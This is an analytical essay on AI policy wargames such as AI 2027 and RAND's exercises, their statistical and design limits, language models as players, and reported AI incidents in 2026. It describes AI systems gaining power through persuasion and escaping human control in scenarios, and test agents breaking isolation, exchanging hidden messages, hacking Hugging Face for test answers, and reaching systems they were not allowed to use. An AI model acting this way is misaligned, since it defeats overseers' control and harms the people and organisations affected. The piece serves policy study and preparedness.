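In *AI 2027*, the White House takes control late and only partly. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers set out their suspicions about Agent-4. Congress sends subpoenas. Foreign allies learn that the United States had been showing them obsolete models. The White House, already nervous about the pace of progress and OpenBrain's power, creates an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

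The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes six to four to continue.

In the games, governments sometimes pay too little attention and cede power to the leading company. This is surprising, because the player acting as president can talk to the head of the company across the table, and everybody knows that the subject is superintelligence. A real president would have to learn of a breakthrough through several layers of officials while dealing with unrelated problems. The players' inattention is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the format, although a player without government experience may overlook powers that a real president would use.

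Formal control may also matter less than access to the machines. In one session, during a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. The AI was trying to follow a set of rules published by OpenAI, so it put principles such as human rights ahead of those instructions. If a government had appointed a majority of the company's board but let an engineer write the instructions, the engineer could have ended up running the company.

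Employees are another possible check, for a time. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version of the exercise adapted for the animal welfare movement and played by 19 of its leaders in Warsaw in September 2025. In the game, vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, which worked briefly. After American companies announced AGI, the employees became replaceable and the US government ordered their dismissal. OpenBrain's employees, however, save their chief executive when Agent-4 already runs much of the company's daily work. The two stories differ on how long staff keep their influence, which matters to a government hoping that whistleblowers and protests will restrain a company.

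### Taking advice from an AI

After the committee's vote, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 build its successor, Agent-5, which soon advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. Agent-5 wins influence by ordinary lobbying and by giving better and faster advice than any person could. By design, the scenario does not give it the ability to talk anyone into anything. Most people with access use it for hours a day, and by 2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

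By then, Agent-5 has a strong argument for getting more authority. It tells the American armed forces that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, and that Agent-5 can design weapons to match them within months. The Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments speed up their military programmes and give their AIs a larger role in them. A general who distrusted the advice would need another source on Chinese weapons, but the analysts who might provide one also use Agent-5.

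In the tabletop session with the power-seeking AI, it similarly became clear that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion before it was superhuman at persuading people. Past a certain point, anyone who mattered needed AI advisers because their rivals had them. The AIs then used every conflict among the people to advance their own goals.

Persuasion could make even a law-abiding AI dangerous. Suppose an AI dislikes some of its rules but obeys them and lets its developers correct it. It can give the developers honest advice on improving the rules, and they may gradually adopt its preferences. The AI would then be allowed to do what the original rules forbade, though nobody had broken a rule. Developers can guard against this by restricting the AI's influence over its own rules, but they would lose the advice of the system that knows those rules best.

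### A cautious president and a cautious China

The organisers have also tried games in which one national leader is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect. In one, an American president led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and people easily kept control. The premise resembles that of the project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes that the government does what the authors advise.

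In another game, China had the same qualities, and its leaders wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance through AI. The companies, Europe, the safety community and everyone else behaved as the organisers expected, and the AIs won easily.

The difference comes from what each country could expect without an agreement. The United States was likely to win the race if it accepted some risk that the AIs would take over. China was likely to lose, so it had reason to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. An agreement required the United States to give up a probable victory, which only a president who feared the AIs would think worthwhile.

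An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided this is. Suppose there are 100 points of influence over the future. If the race continues and people stay in control, the United States gets 90 points and China gets 10. If the AIs take over, both get nothing. A treaty would pause AI and give the United States 70 points and China 30. Worried leaders put the chance of an AI takeover at 40 percent in a race and 5 percent under the treaty. Unworried leaders put it at zero in both cases.

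| Leader | Expected points from racing | Expected points from the treaty | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried American president | 54 | 66.5 | Yes |
| Unworried American president | 90 | 70 | No |
| Worried Chinese leader | 6 | 28.5 | Yes |
| Unworried Chinese leader | 10 | 30 | Yes |

China signs the treaty whether or not its leader is worried, so its adoption depends entirely on the American president. A change of attitude in Washington was therefore enough for a pause, but the same change in Beijing was not.

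A worried China could still persuade an unworried president by asking for less. If the treaty gave the United States 92 points and China eight, the president would gain two points compared with racing, and China would expect 7.6 points instead of six. But China would have to accept American dominance, which the Chinese team in the game found as unacceptable as extinction, so the team had no offer that the United States would want.

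China was also short of allies and time. In the game with the cautious president, where the United States proposed the agreement, even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support China's counterproposal. In the game with the cautious China, its leaders could invest more in safety than the Americans and put all their resources into closing the gap in computing power, and still have little influence over a leading company that didn't care about the danger. That game began about nine months before superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and nine months is too short to build enough chip factories to change that.

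Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, and its best chance may have been to press for an agreement from the first round. It could also have tried to reduce the American lead by force. During the game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 30 months of Taiwanese production, one month's output adds about 3 percent to it. After an attack destroys two thirds of the stock, the same output adds 10 percent. Destroying a rival's data centres would therefore give both countries more reason to seize or blockade Taiwan.

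The two games differed in more than the nationality of the cautious leader. The groups played different stories, and in the Chinese game the dice gave the AI power-seeking goals. If its goals had been harmless, the failure to reach a pause might not have hurt anyone. Both games made the leader competent as well as worried, so they can't show whether a worried but disorganised president would have succeeded. The bargaining problem doesn't depend on how well anyone played, and it also arises in the project's own story, *AI 2027*. There, a frightened Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The American public mostly wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's managers tell the president that there is no reason to stop while America is winning, and he agrees.

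### Keeping a pause

Sentient Futures ran the exercise once in its original form and twice with scenarios about animals. In the Warsaw game, which began in January 2029, the countries agreed to pause AI, but the agreement soon collapsed. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China made a deal with the European Union for chip components, and by the last round China was stockpiling food for a war. Sentient Futures reports that all its runs moved towards conflict between the United States and China. The players were campaigners, not diplomats, and the organisers describe their starting scenario as an amateur forecast. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence of how governments would behave than of how easily the game moves towards war.

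The Warsaw collapse and the American pause that held are consistent with the bargaining example. An agreement is fragile if one side still expects to gain by racing, and a pause changes those expectations over time. As China builds more chip factories, it may come to think it could win the race. The American president may hand the treaty to a successor who never feared the AIs.

*AI 2027* suggests a mechanism that could deter the United States and China from cheating on a treaty. They would jointly design a new superintelligence that had to obey the treaty, then replace their own systems with it in stages, each watching the other. If China cheated when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that already ran the new system, as well as every American one. Hidden data centres would be risky too, because the cheating country's own computers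 would look for them.

The mechanism works only if engineers can make a superintelligence obey a written document. In the story's worse ending, they can't, and the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor that serves the AIs instead. Governments would need a pause to give researchers time to solve this problem, so they would have to enforce the pause without the mechanism.

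## How far the results can be trusted

A pause in AI development held in one of the AI Futures Project's games but collapsed in the Warsaw version of the exercise. The two games show that players can reach either result, and roughly how they got there, but not that a real pause would have an even chance of holding. Goldblum and Reddie, who have designed games about nuclear weapons, argue in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023) that a game played only once represents "a" possible future and cannot identify the most likely one. They think designers and players tend to generalise too readily from the results.

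### What a game can establish

Goldblum and Reddie distinguish between teaching games, exploratory games and analytical games. In an exploratory game, experienced people talk through a problem while the organisers note what information the players want before deciding. An analytical game is meant to answer a specific question, such as whether hypersonic missiles make the world less stable. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often treat exploratory games as analytical ones.

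RAND's Day After exercises are exploratory by this definition, and other people can check many of the gaps that players identify. If a mock committee finds that nobody knows who may order the shutdown of imported robots, a government lawyer can look up the answer. There is no similar way to check whether a real committee would have sabotaged LING MAO.

To justify using games on a problem that nobody fully understands, Smith and colleagues cite *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, a 1996 essay by Edward Parson, a specialist in environmental policy. The blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007) summarises his verdicts on four uses of games:

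- **Experiments:** mostly unsuitable, because researchers can't repeat a complex game under controlled conditions.
- **Instruction:** doubtful, because it assumes that the designers have captured the essence of the problem, and that the decision-makers don't already know something more important.
- **New ideas:** the main benefit of the games that people had run up to then.
- **Combining knowledge:** promising, because a game can bring technical, political and economic expertise to bear on one decision, but few organisers had tried it.

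Parson's *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (1996) describes a test run in July 1995, in which 25 people from 16 countries played the European Union, Russia, China and the United States at climate conferences in 2005 and 2020. Following his own advice, Parson explicitly excluded predicting the future and testing hypotheses from its goals. His scenario for 2005 included a new American administration that had campaigned on environmental protection. The actual administration that year, George W. Bush's, had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty. A forecast that relied on the scenario's administration would have failed, but players' objections to a method of checking whether countries kept their promises could still have been sound.

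The role-play research that Avin and colleagues cited is some evidence that games can predict. Those researchers could compare the predictions with the outcomes of real conflicts. Nobody can yet do this for an AGI crisis, though the incidents of 2026 allow a partial comparison.

### What four, six or 43 runs can show

Suppose that the groups in six runs all chose the same option. If a real committee would choose it with probability p, six independent groups would all choose it with probability p^6, which is about 5 percent when p = 0.61. The true rate is therefore at least 61 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For n unanimous runs, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n).

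| Exercise | Runs | Lower bound if every group had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian exercise | 1 | 5% |
| European exercises | 3 | 37% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 47% |
| Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise | 6 each | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 74% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 93% |

Even when four out of four groups choose an option, real committees could therefore reject it more often than not. With six groups, a single dissent would lower the bound from 61 to 42 percent.

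Even these figures make the AI exercises look more reliable than they are, because the after-action reports mostly record what came up, not what each group decided. Smith and colleagues write, for example, that at least some participants in all four runs thought only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks. Suppose that just one player in five holds this view and that each of them mentions it. In a group of 12, the chance that at least one person raises it is 93 percent. The chance that it comes up in all four runs is about 75 percent, so a view that most players don't share can easily be reported as appearing "in all exercises".

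Having many players doesn't make the results much more reliable. Fifty people in four groups are not 50 independent observations, because they hear one another's arguments, and one forceful former official can sway a whole group. The groups also share a script, and if it pushes them all towards one option, the organisers learn little more from six runs than from one.

As a remedy, Goldblum and Reddie propose controlled experiments, in which researchers run the same game many times, change one feature in half of the runs and randomly assign players to the two versions. They helped build SIGNAL, a nuclear game in which researchers control which weapons each player has. Its results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Their team published the game manual and explained its design decisions so that others could repeat the study or criticize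 it.

An AI version could tell half the groups in Two Moonshots that government testers had confirmed the company's claim to have AGI, and the other half that the company had refused to let the testers in. The researchers would count how many groups recommended an emergency programme. If the true rates were 80 and 50 percent, they would need about 39 groups of each kind, or 78 runs, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. RAND did 52 runs in its first year, spread across nine scenarios.

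Smith and colleagues at RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency's scenario and courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible when the aim is a better discussion, but Goldblum and Reddie criticise series of games that change like this because researchers can no longer compare the runs properly. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer write in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted social science methods.

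Having few runs is much less of a problem for finding ideas. If a useful point occurs to one group in four, the chance that it comes up at least once is 68 percent in four runs and 94 percent in ten. Only one Robot Insurgency group realised that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone network, but one mention was enough because anyone can judge the point on its merits. This is a good argument for RAND's policy of running many cheap sessions with varied players. It also means that a single long exercise, such as the one in Ottawa, probably missed a good deal.

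### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues publish a breakdown of the people who played Robot Insurgency, in which "principals" are the most senior current or former officials. The former officials who took part included deputy secretaries, who rank just below the cabinet.

| Run | Principals | Other government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
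| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| **All** | **7** | **10** | **18** | **15** | **50** |

Two thirds of the mock cabinet members were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third group had no principals and nine junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth group had worked in government. Smith and colleagues attribute findings to "one exercise" or "two exercises" without saying which, so a reader can't tell whether the worry about the telephone network came from eleven officials or from a group of mostly junior analysts.

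It isn't known how much it matters whether the players are analysts or officials. Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, list the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" players as an open question, along with the effects of group size and of playing on a computer. Analysts may know more about AI than most officials, but they are less likely to know which powers an agency is reluctant to use, or how a secretary of state behaves when the Treasury objects.

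The officials were not typical either. RAND first identified people whose current or last office dealt with AI policy, then added agencies whose work AGI might affect. It also took recommendations from invitees and its own AI specialists, and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a reasonable way to find people with something to contribute, but it tends to leave out officials who think AGI is nonsense, who might well sit on the real committee and influence the president. Their absence probably makes the mock committees quicker to accept the premise, and perhaps quicker to act on it.

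Selection bias is even stronger in Intelligence Rising, which found its players by word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the 38 games not played at conferences by type of group. Half were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, and four were for AI companies. The list has no category for governments. Of all 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

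A finding is more convincing when it goes against the players' bias. Many of these players worried about AI safety before the exercise, so the fact that they usually raced anyway is more persuasive than the same result from players who had never thought about the subject. When such players recommend more safety research, the result could be due entirely to who was invited.

### What the script decides in advance

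In a Day After exercise, the second turn usually makes things worse, because a crisis that resolved itself would waste the players' time. Parson had the same problem with his climate change scenarios. He wrote that they had to keep the issue "still relevant, and still difficult", so each one assumed that earlier efforts had failed or new difficulties had appeared. Players can't learn from such games how often this kind of crisis resolves itself. They may also learn to expect the worst, which would be a poor habit for an official who has to deal with several false alarms for each real emergency.

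Most of the scenarios also make the dangerous capability real. LING MAO works, the virus exists, and the rogue agents really are rogue. Two Moonshots is better because the players have to judge the company's claim themselves. It would be easy to write a variant of Robot Insurgency in which the second briefing blamed ordinary criminals. That would show whether the measures players took against rogue AI were worth their drawbacks when there was no rogue AI.

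Each scenario assumes that its disaster happens, so the exercises can't show which disaster governments should spend money preparing for. A government choosing between disease surveillance and shutdown plans for robots needs an estimate from another source of how likely each crisis is.

A Day After exercise has no opponent, which hides how a rival would respond and also affects the American team. Goldblum and Reddie think much of a wargame's value comes from making players live with the consequences of their decisions. When the second turn is scripted, players have less reason to think hard about what could go wrong.

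The games' short format is another reason for caution. The recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis lasted 43 hours, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The discussion on the first day was mostly about air strikes, but Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days later. In a two-hour game in October 1962, experienced Americans might well have favoured bombing. Many Cyber Surprise players argued for aggressive action, but they might have changed their minds after a week of argument.

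Low stakes could make players either bolder or more cautious. Nobody will lose an election, be sued or die, so some will try bold moves out of curiosity. Others will be more cautious than they would be at work, because colleagues are watching and nothing in the exercise frightens them. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, still see the resemblance to real decision-making as an advantage of wargames over other research methods. This is fair, since the alternative is often a questionnaire. A Day After exercise most resembles real decision-making in the first half hour, when busy people with different jobs hear bad news and start asking the questions that lead to the exercises' best findings.

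### Who writes the report, and who pays

RAND's analysts write the scenario, run the session and choose which of the players' concerns count as key issues. Smith and colleagues state openly that they chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency. That choice is defensible, but it partly explains a finding that the United States needs to prepare for rogue AI. Findings the organisers had no obvious reason to want are more informative, such as the players' preoccupation with China in a game mainly about rogue AI.

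Intelligence Rising's designers said they wanted to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. These aims can conflict. Players often objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to control what happened next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection under the heading of common misconceptions. They allow that the players might have been judging markets realistically, but also suggest a blind spot, citing the East India Company as a precedent for such a powerful company. Parson's essay recommends a critical discussion after the game, where players can challenge the design on equal terms with the designers. In a Day After exercise, players reassess their decisions at the end, but Smith and colleagues don't report whether the players found the scenario plausible.

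RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work out of its own income and gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, where much of Intelligence Rising was developed. The Long-Term Future Fund provided the first money for the Intelligence Rising study. Several of these funders support work on catastrophic risks from AI, so the two best-documented series of exercises rely on a fairly small group of donors with similar concerns.

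RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings, and the Robot Insurgency report shows no sign of such influence. Funding more plausibly affects which questions are made into games. An organisation whose donors worried mainly about wasted public money might have written a scenario in which a government spends billions on a company that made an exaggerated claim.

Goldblum and Reddie warn that in the worst case a sponsor could steer a game towards results that justify its own programme. The best protection is for outsiders to be able to rerun the exercise. Smith and colleagues describe their method in enough detail for another institute to copy the format, but repeating the same game would require the full briefings.

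### The organisers' answer, and the effect on players

Girven answers most of these objections by saying that RAND aims at preparedness, not prediction. That is a good reply as far as the lists of missing plans are concerned, because a missing plan is worth writing even without an estimate of how likely the scenario is.

In a note on future work, Smith and colleagues write that running one scenario enough times would let the team judge which policies are best for the government. More runs would reduce the influence of chance and of unusual players, but they would not correct for a script that always makes the danger real or an invitation list drawn from people interested in AI. To recommend one policy over another, RAND would need the comparisons that Smith and colleagues propose, such as giving some groups better attribution and others none.

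Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that the exercises change players for the better. Their impression, formed during and just after the games, was that players became more willing to discuss drastic change, humbler about their own strategies and more aware of cybersecurity. A separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way when they wrote. Neither their paper nor the Robot Insurgency report measures the effect on participants.

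Measuring a game's effect on officials would not be very hard. Researchers could question them before the game, straight afterwards and six months later, and compare them with similar officials who had spent the same two hours reading a briefing paper. The six-month interview would matter most, because a game can change what officials say that day without affecting what they put in next year's budget. A lasting change of mind would be an improvement only if the scenario was broadly right, which is why Parson objects to using games for instruction.

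### Language models as players

Officials' time is scarce, so some researchers have language models play instead. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which models can write the scenario, play the roles and decide what happens next. It took under a minute to finish a tabletop exercise about an AI incident that would take a small group of people 20 minutes or more.

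In a second test, models played the leaders of two invented countries disputing a province. Hogan and Brennen told each model to play a dove, who avoids war at all costs, or a hawk, who would start one if necessary, and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once between two doves, four times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the raw probabilities too seriously.

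Their warning applies however many games the computer plays. Two thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of how often this model, with these instructions, goes to war, but they would be no better a guide to real governments than the 20 runs were. More runs don't reduce the error that comes from the difference between the model and a person. The instructions also allowed the hawks to start a war, so the result mostly shows that the model followed its instructions.

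Newer studies suggest that the difference between models and people is large. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Real leaders have backed down in nuclear crises, as Soviet leaders did when they withdrew missiles from Cuba in return for American concessions.

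Deadlines also changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three that had a deadline. This should worry anyone planning to have models play the AI exercises, which nearly always include a deadline.

Payne also summarises a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others that compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario involving the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour. If CSIS's agent behaved similarly, the House committee members who played Red Kraken faced a Beijing that was less willing to compromise than the real one might be.

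Payne thinks simulations with AI models as players are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Few researchers have the data to do this. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study in which eight models bargain over Greenland, has no human players for comparison. It recommends giving policy students or experts the same roles and the same eight possible actions.

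RAND is well placed to make this comparison because it has notes from dozens of human sessions. It could give models the Robot Insurgency briefings and check whether their responses include the same questions, leave out the same points and divide over the same choices as those of the human players. If so, RAND could use models to test hundreds of small script changes and keep its human players for those that seemed to matter.

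RAND published its first AGI game reports in October 2025, and developers train models on text from the internet. A newer model that recommends faster attribution and a back channel to Beijing may therefore be repeating reports of the exercise from its training data. To rule this out, RAND would have to test the models on a scenario whose results it has not yet published.

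## How the exercises compare with real AI incidents in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than anything in the games, so they can't show what a cabinet would do after an attack as deadly as the one in Robot Insurgency. They do show who held the evidence, which powers governments used and how long it took to find out who was responsible. The games had given reason to expect trouble with all three.

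### What happened, and when people found out

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents should have worked alone but found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

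Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Its investigators connected this to the attack the next day, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21.

Another case took much longer to come out. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that officials would probably never have known otherwise. The Western Journal is a partisan source, and its article draws on reporting in The Atlantic.

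The US government had a similar surprise when an AI model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was testing the model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications.

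| Incident | When it happened | When the developer told those affected or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 | About a week |
| Files on the Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 | 12 weeks |
| Visa applications | May to August | October | One to five months |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy e-mails secretly, but never runs them | A few weeks before disclosure | November 18, according to Hindustan Times | A few weeks |

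### The developer didn't know either

Players in Robot Insurgency spent much of the first turn on attribution, and the script gave them the answer after a week. In the real incident, OpenAI found the answer nine days after the intrusion began, which is close to the script's timing. But investigators needed only a day after the alarm was raised. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, but nobody there had reason to connect them with the attack until July 19.

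*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

The games had prepared officials for a company that exaggerates, as in Two Moonshots, or one that plays down its model's abilities, as the FlowGPT developer might. In the July incident, the company did not know what its agents had done. If an American official had called OpenAI on July 17 to ask whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company would probably have denied it in good faith.

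OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the messages or their importance. They closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

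RAND's players wanted a government team that could analyse an unfamiliar model within days. Such a team would have started with Hugging Face's machines. It might have been quicker to ask every company with models this capable to search its own records for the same three days.

Neither step would have helped with the Medicare files, because there was no visible attack to investigate. RAND's scenarios begin after someone has noticed a problem. In a useful variant, players would receive a letter from a company admitting that its agents had entered a government system 12 weeks earlier, and would then decide what to check next. Officials will probably face this situation again. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

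### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to events between July 7 and 13. That period leaves out the signs in May and most of the following week, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. For those events the public depends on OpenAI's account, which the security company CrowdStrike helped to check.

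Still, OpenAI disclosed more than one would expect from the games. It published a 37-page report that included its own mistakes, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages. OpenAI may have had less to lose by explaining the attack because Hugging Face had already made it public. That reasoning applies less to the Medicare disclosure if Kwon was right that officials would never have found out.

Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI less than a mock cabinet would have. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems and begun reconstructing it, using its own open-source models, before the two companies were in contact. The defenders used AI against AI agents, as some Robot Insurgency players had wanted to do. Freely available models were part of the defence in July, whereas the FlowGPT officials had faced one only as a danger.

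### Incident, near miss or crisis

The FlowGPT officials lost time arguing over whether they were in a crisis. In 2026, the companies chose what to call the incidents. OpenAI called the July attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". In September it also introduced its own framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six more examples (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

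On October 16, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA offered a common definition of a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), their voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 29 told federal officials to say that instead of "artificial intelligence". A control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

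By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was clearly an incident. The e-mail scripts look more like a near miss, since the agent never ran them. The definition sets no threshold for when an incident should go to the president. Under the guidance, companies set their own criteria and severity scores, and severity scoring is listed as an area for future work. A company could therefore give a low score to something that a cabinet would want to hear about immediately.

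The definition also excludes anything a hostile person tells an AI to do, so the criminals' use of AI in the FlowGPT scenario would not count. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers in a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. CrowdStrike found that the hacker had also asked an Anthropic product for help finding places to sell the data. Restricting any single developer might have done little, the same problem the European officials faced when the open competitor appeared.

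### Authority assembled afterwards

In RAND's games, the Principals Committee meets at once and its members argue about what to do, but after the July attack, the White House first had to decide who would be in charge.

It had set up a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine advanced models before their public release. The scheme wouldn't necessarily have caught the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. By early August the White House was working privately with companies on safety measures, while members of Congress criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

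On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promise internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditing and board oversight, all of it voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

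Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, on October 4, 80 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It resembles RAND's mock committee in that the vice president and the defence secretary are members, but its vice chairs include the heads of the consumer protection and federal personnel agencies.

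Anthropic's visa applications were the new body's first test. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately, although no federal law required this. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the body's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, reported on October 15 in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted a charter and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. Two Moonshots players had wanted officials and companies to settle such arrangements before an emergency.

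Under its charter, the force is to consider whether the law should require companies to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has spoken as if the responsibility already existed. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

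Since then the government has added detail to the promises but has not made them binding. On December 3 it met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of December, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. An independent committee of each board "will aim" to meet by then too.

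The force has also discussed how to persuade banks, power companies and other essential services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Robot Insurgency players had faced the same problem. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is concerned mainly with foreign agents and criminals who misuse AI. Prosecutors may find it harder to decide whom to charge when nobody told the AI agents to attack.

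### Company pauses and government restraint

The companies decided for themselves when to stop. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and delayed its largest training runs. In September, after an agent got around its limits on internet access, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

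This differs clearly from Intelligence Rising, where no team ready to deploy a transformative system held back over safety. But those teams were one move from winning, and a company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks. OpenAI also began releasing Astra, its next flagship model, on September 3, so its caution over the summer did not stop it from competing.

In June, the American government showed it could command an AI company when it issued Anthropic an order on foreign access, but its public response to the July attack relied on talks and voluntary commitments.

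The European Commission used a more formal tool, requests for information. The EU's AI Act lets it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, and fine those that refuse or mislead it. It is less clear how far this power covers a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the one mainly responsible for the July attack.

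On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents, as Robot Insurgency players had requested. Neither country has yet had to use it while suspecting the other of an attack, which is when the players expected cooperation to be hardest.

No government publicly responded to these incidents with military force or sabotage, and none ordered a general shutdown. Many Cyber Surprise players had wanted to attack, but the situations differ so much that governments' restraint in 2026 is weak evidence against the games. The July agents obtained limited private data, and Hugging Face had stopped them before the US government had much to decide. The company responsible was American and admitted what had happened. Nobody was about to lose a capability, so governments risked little by waiting.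 A closer test would be agents from a Chinese laboratory damaging an American power grid while Beijing denied everything.

The July agents were also easier to stop than those in Robot Insurgency because they ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the test runs once it understood what was happening. Under the October guidance, companies should watch especially for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, because a company could not shut down a copy running on somebody else's computer.

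### Who rehearses now

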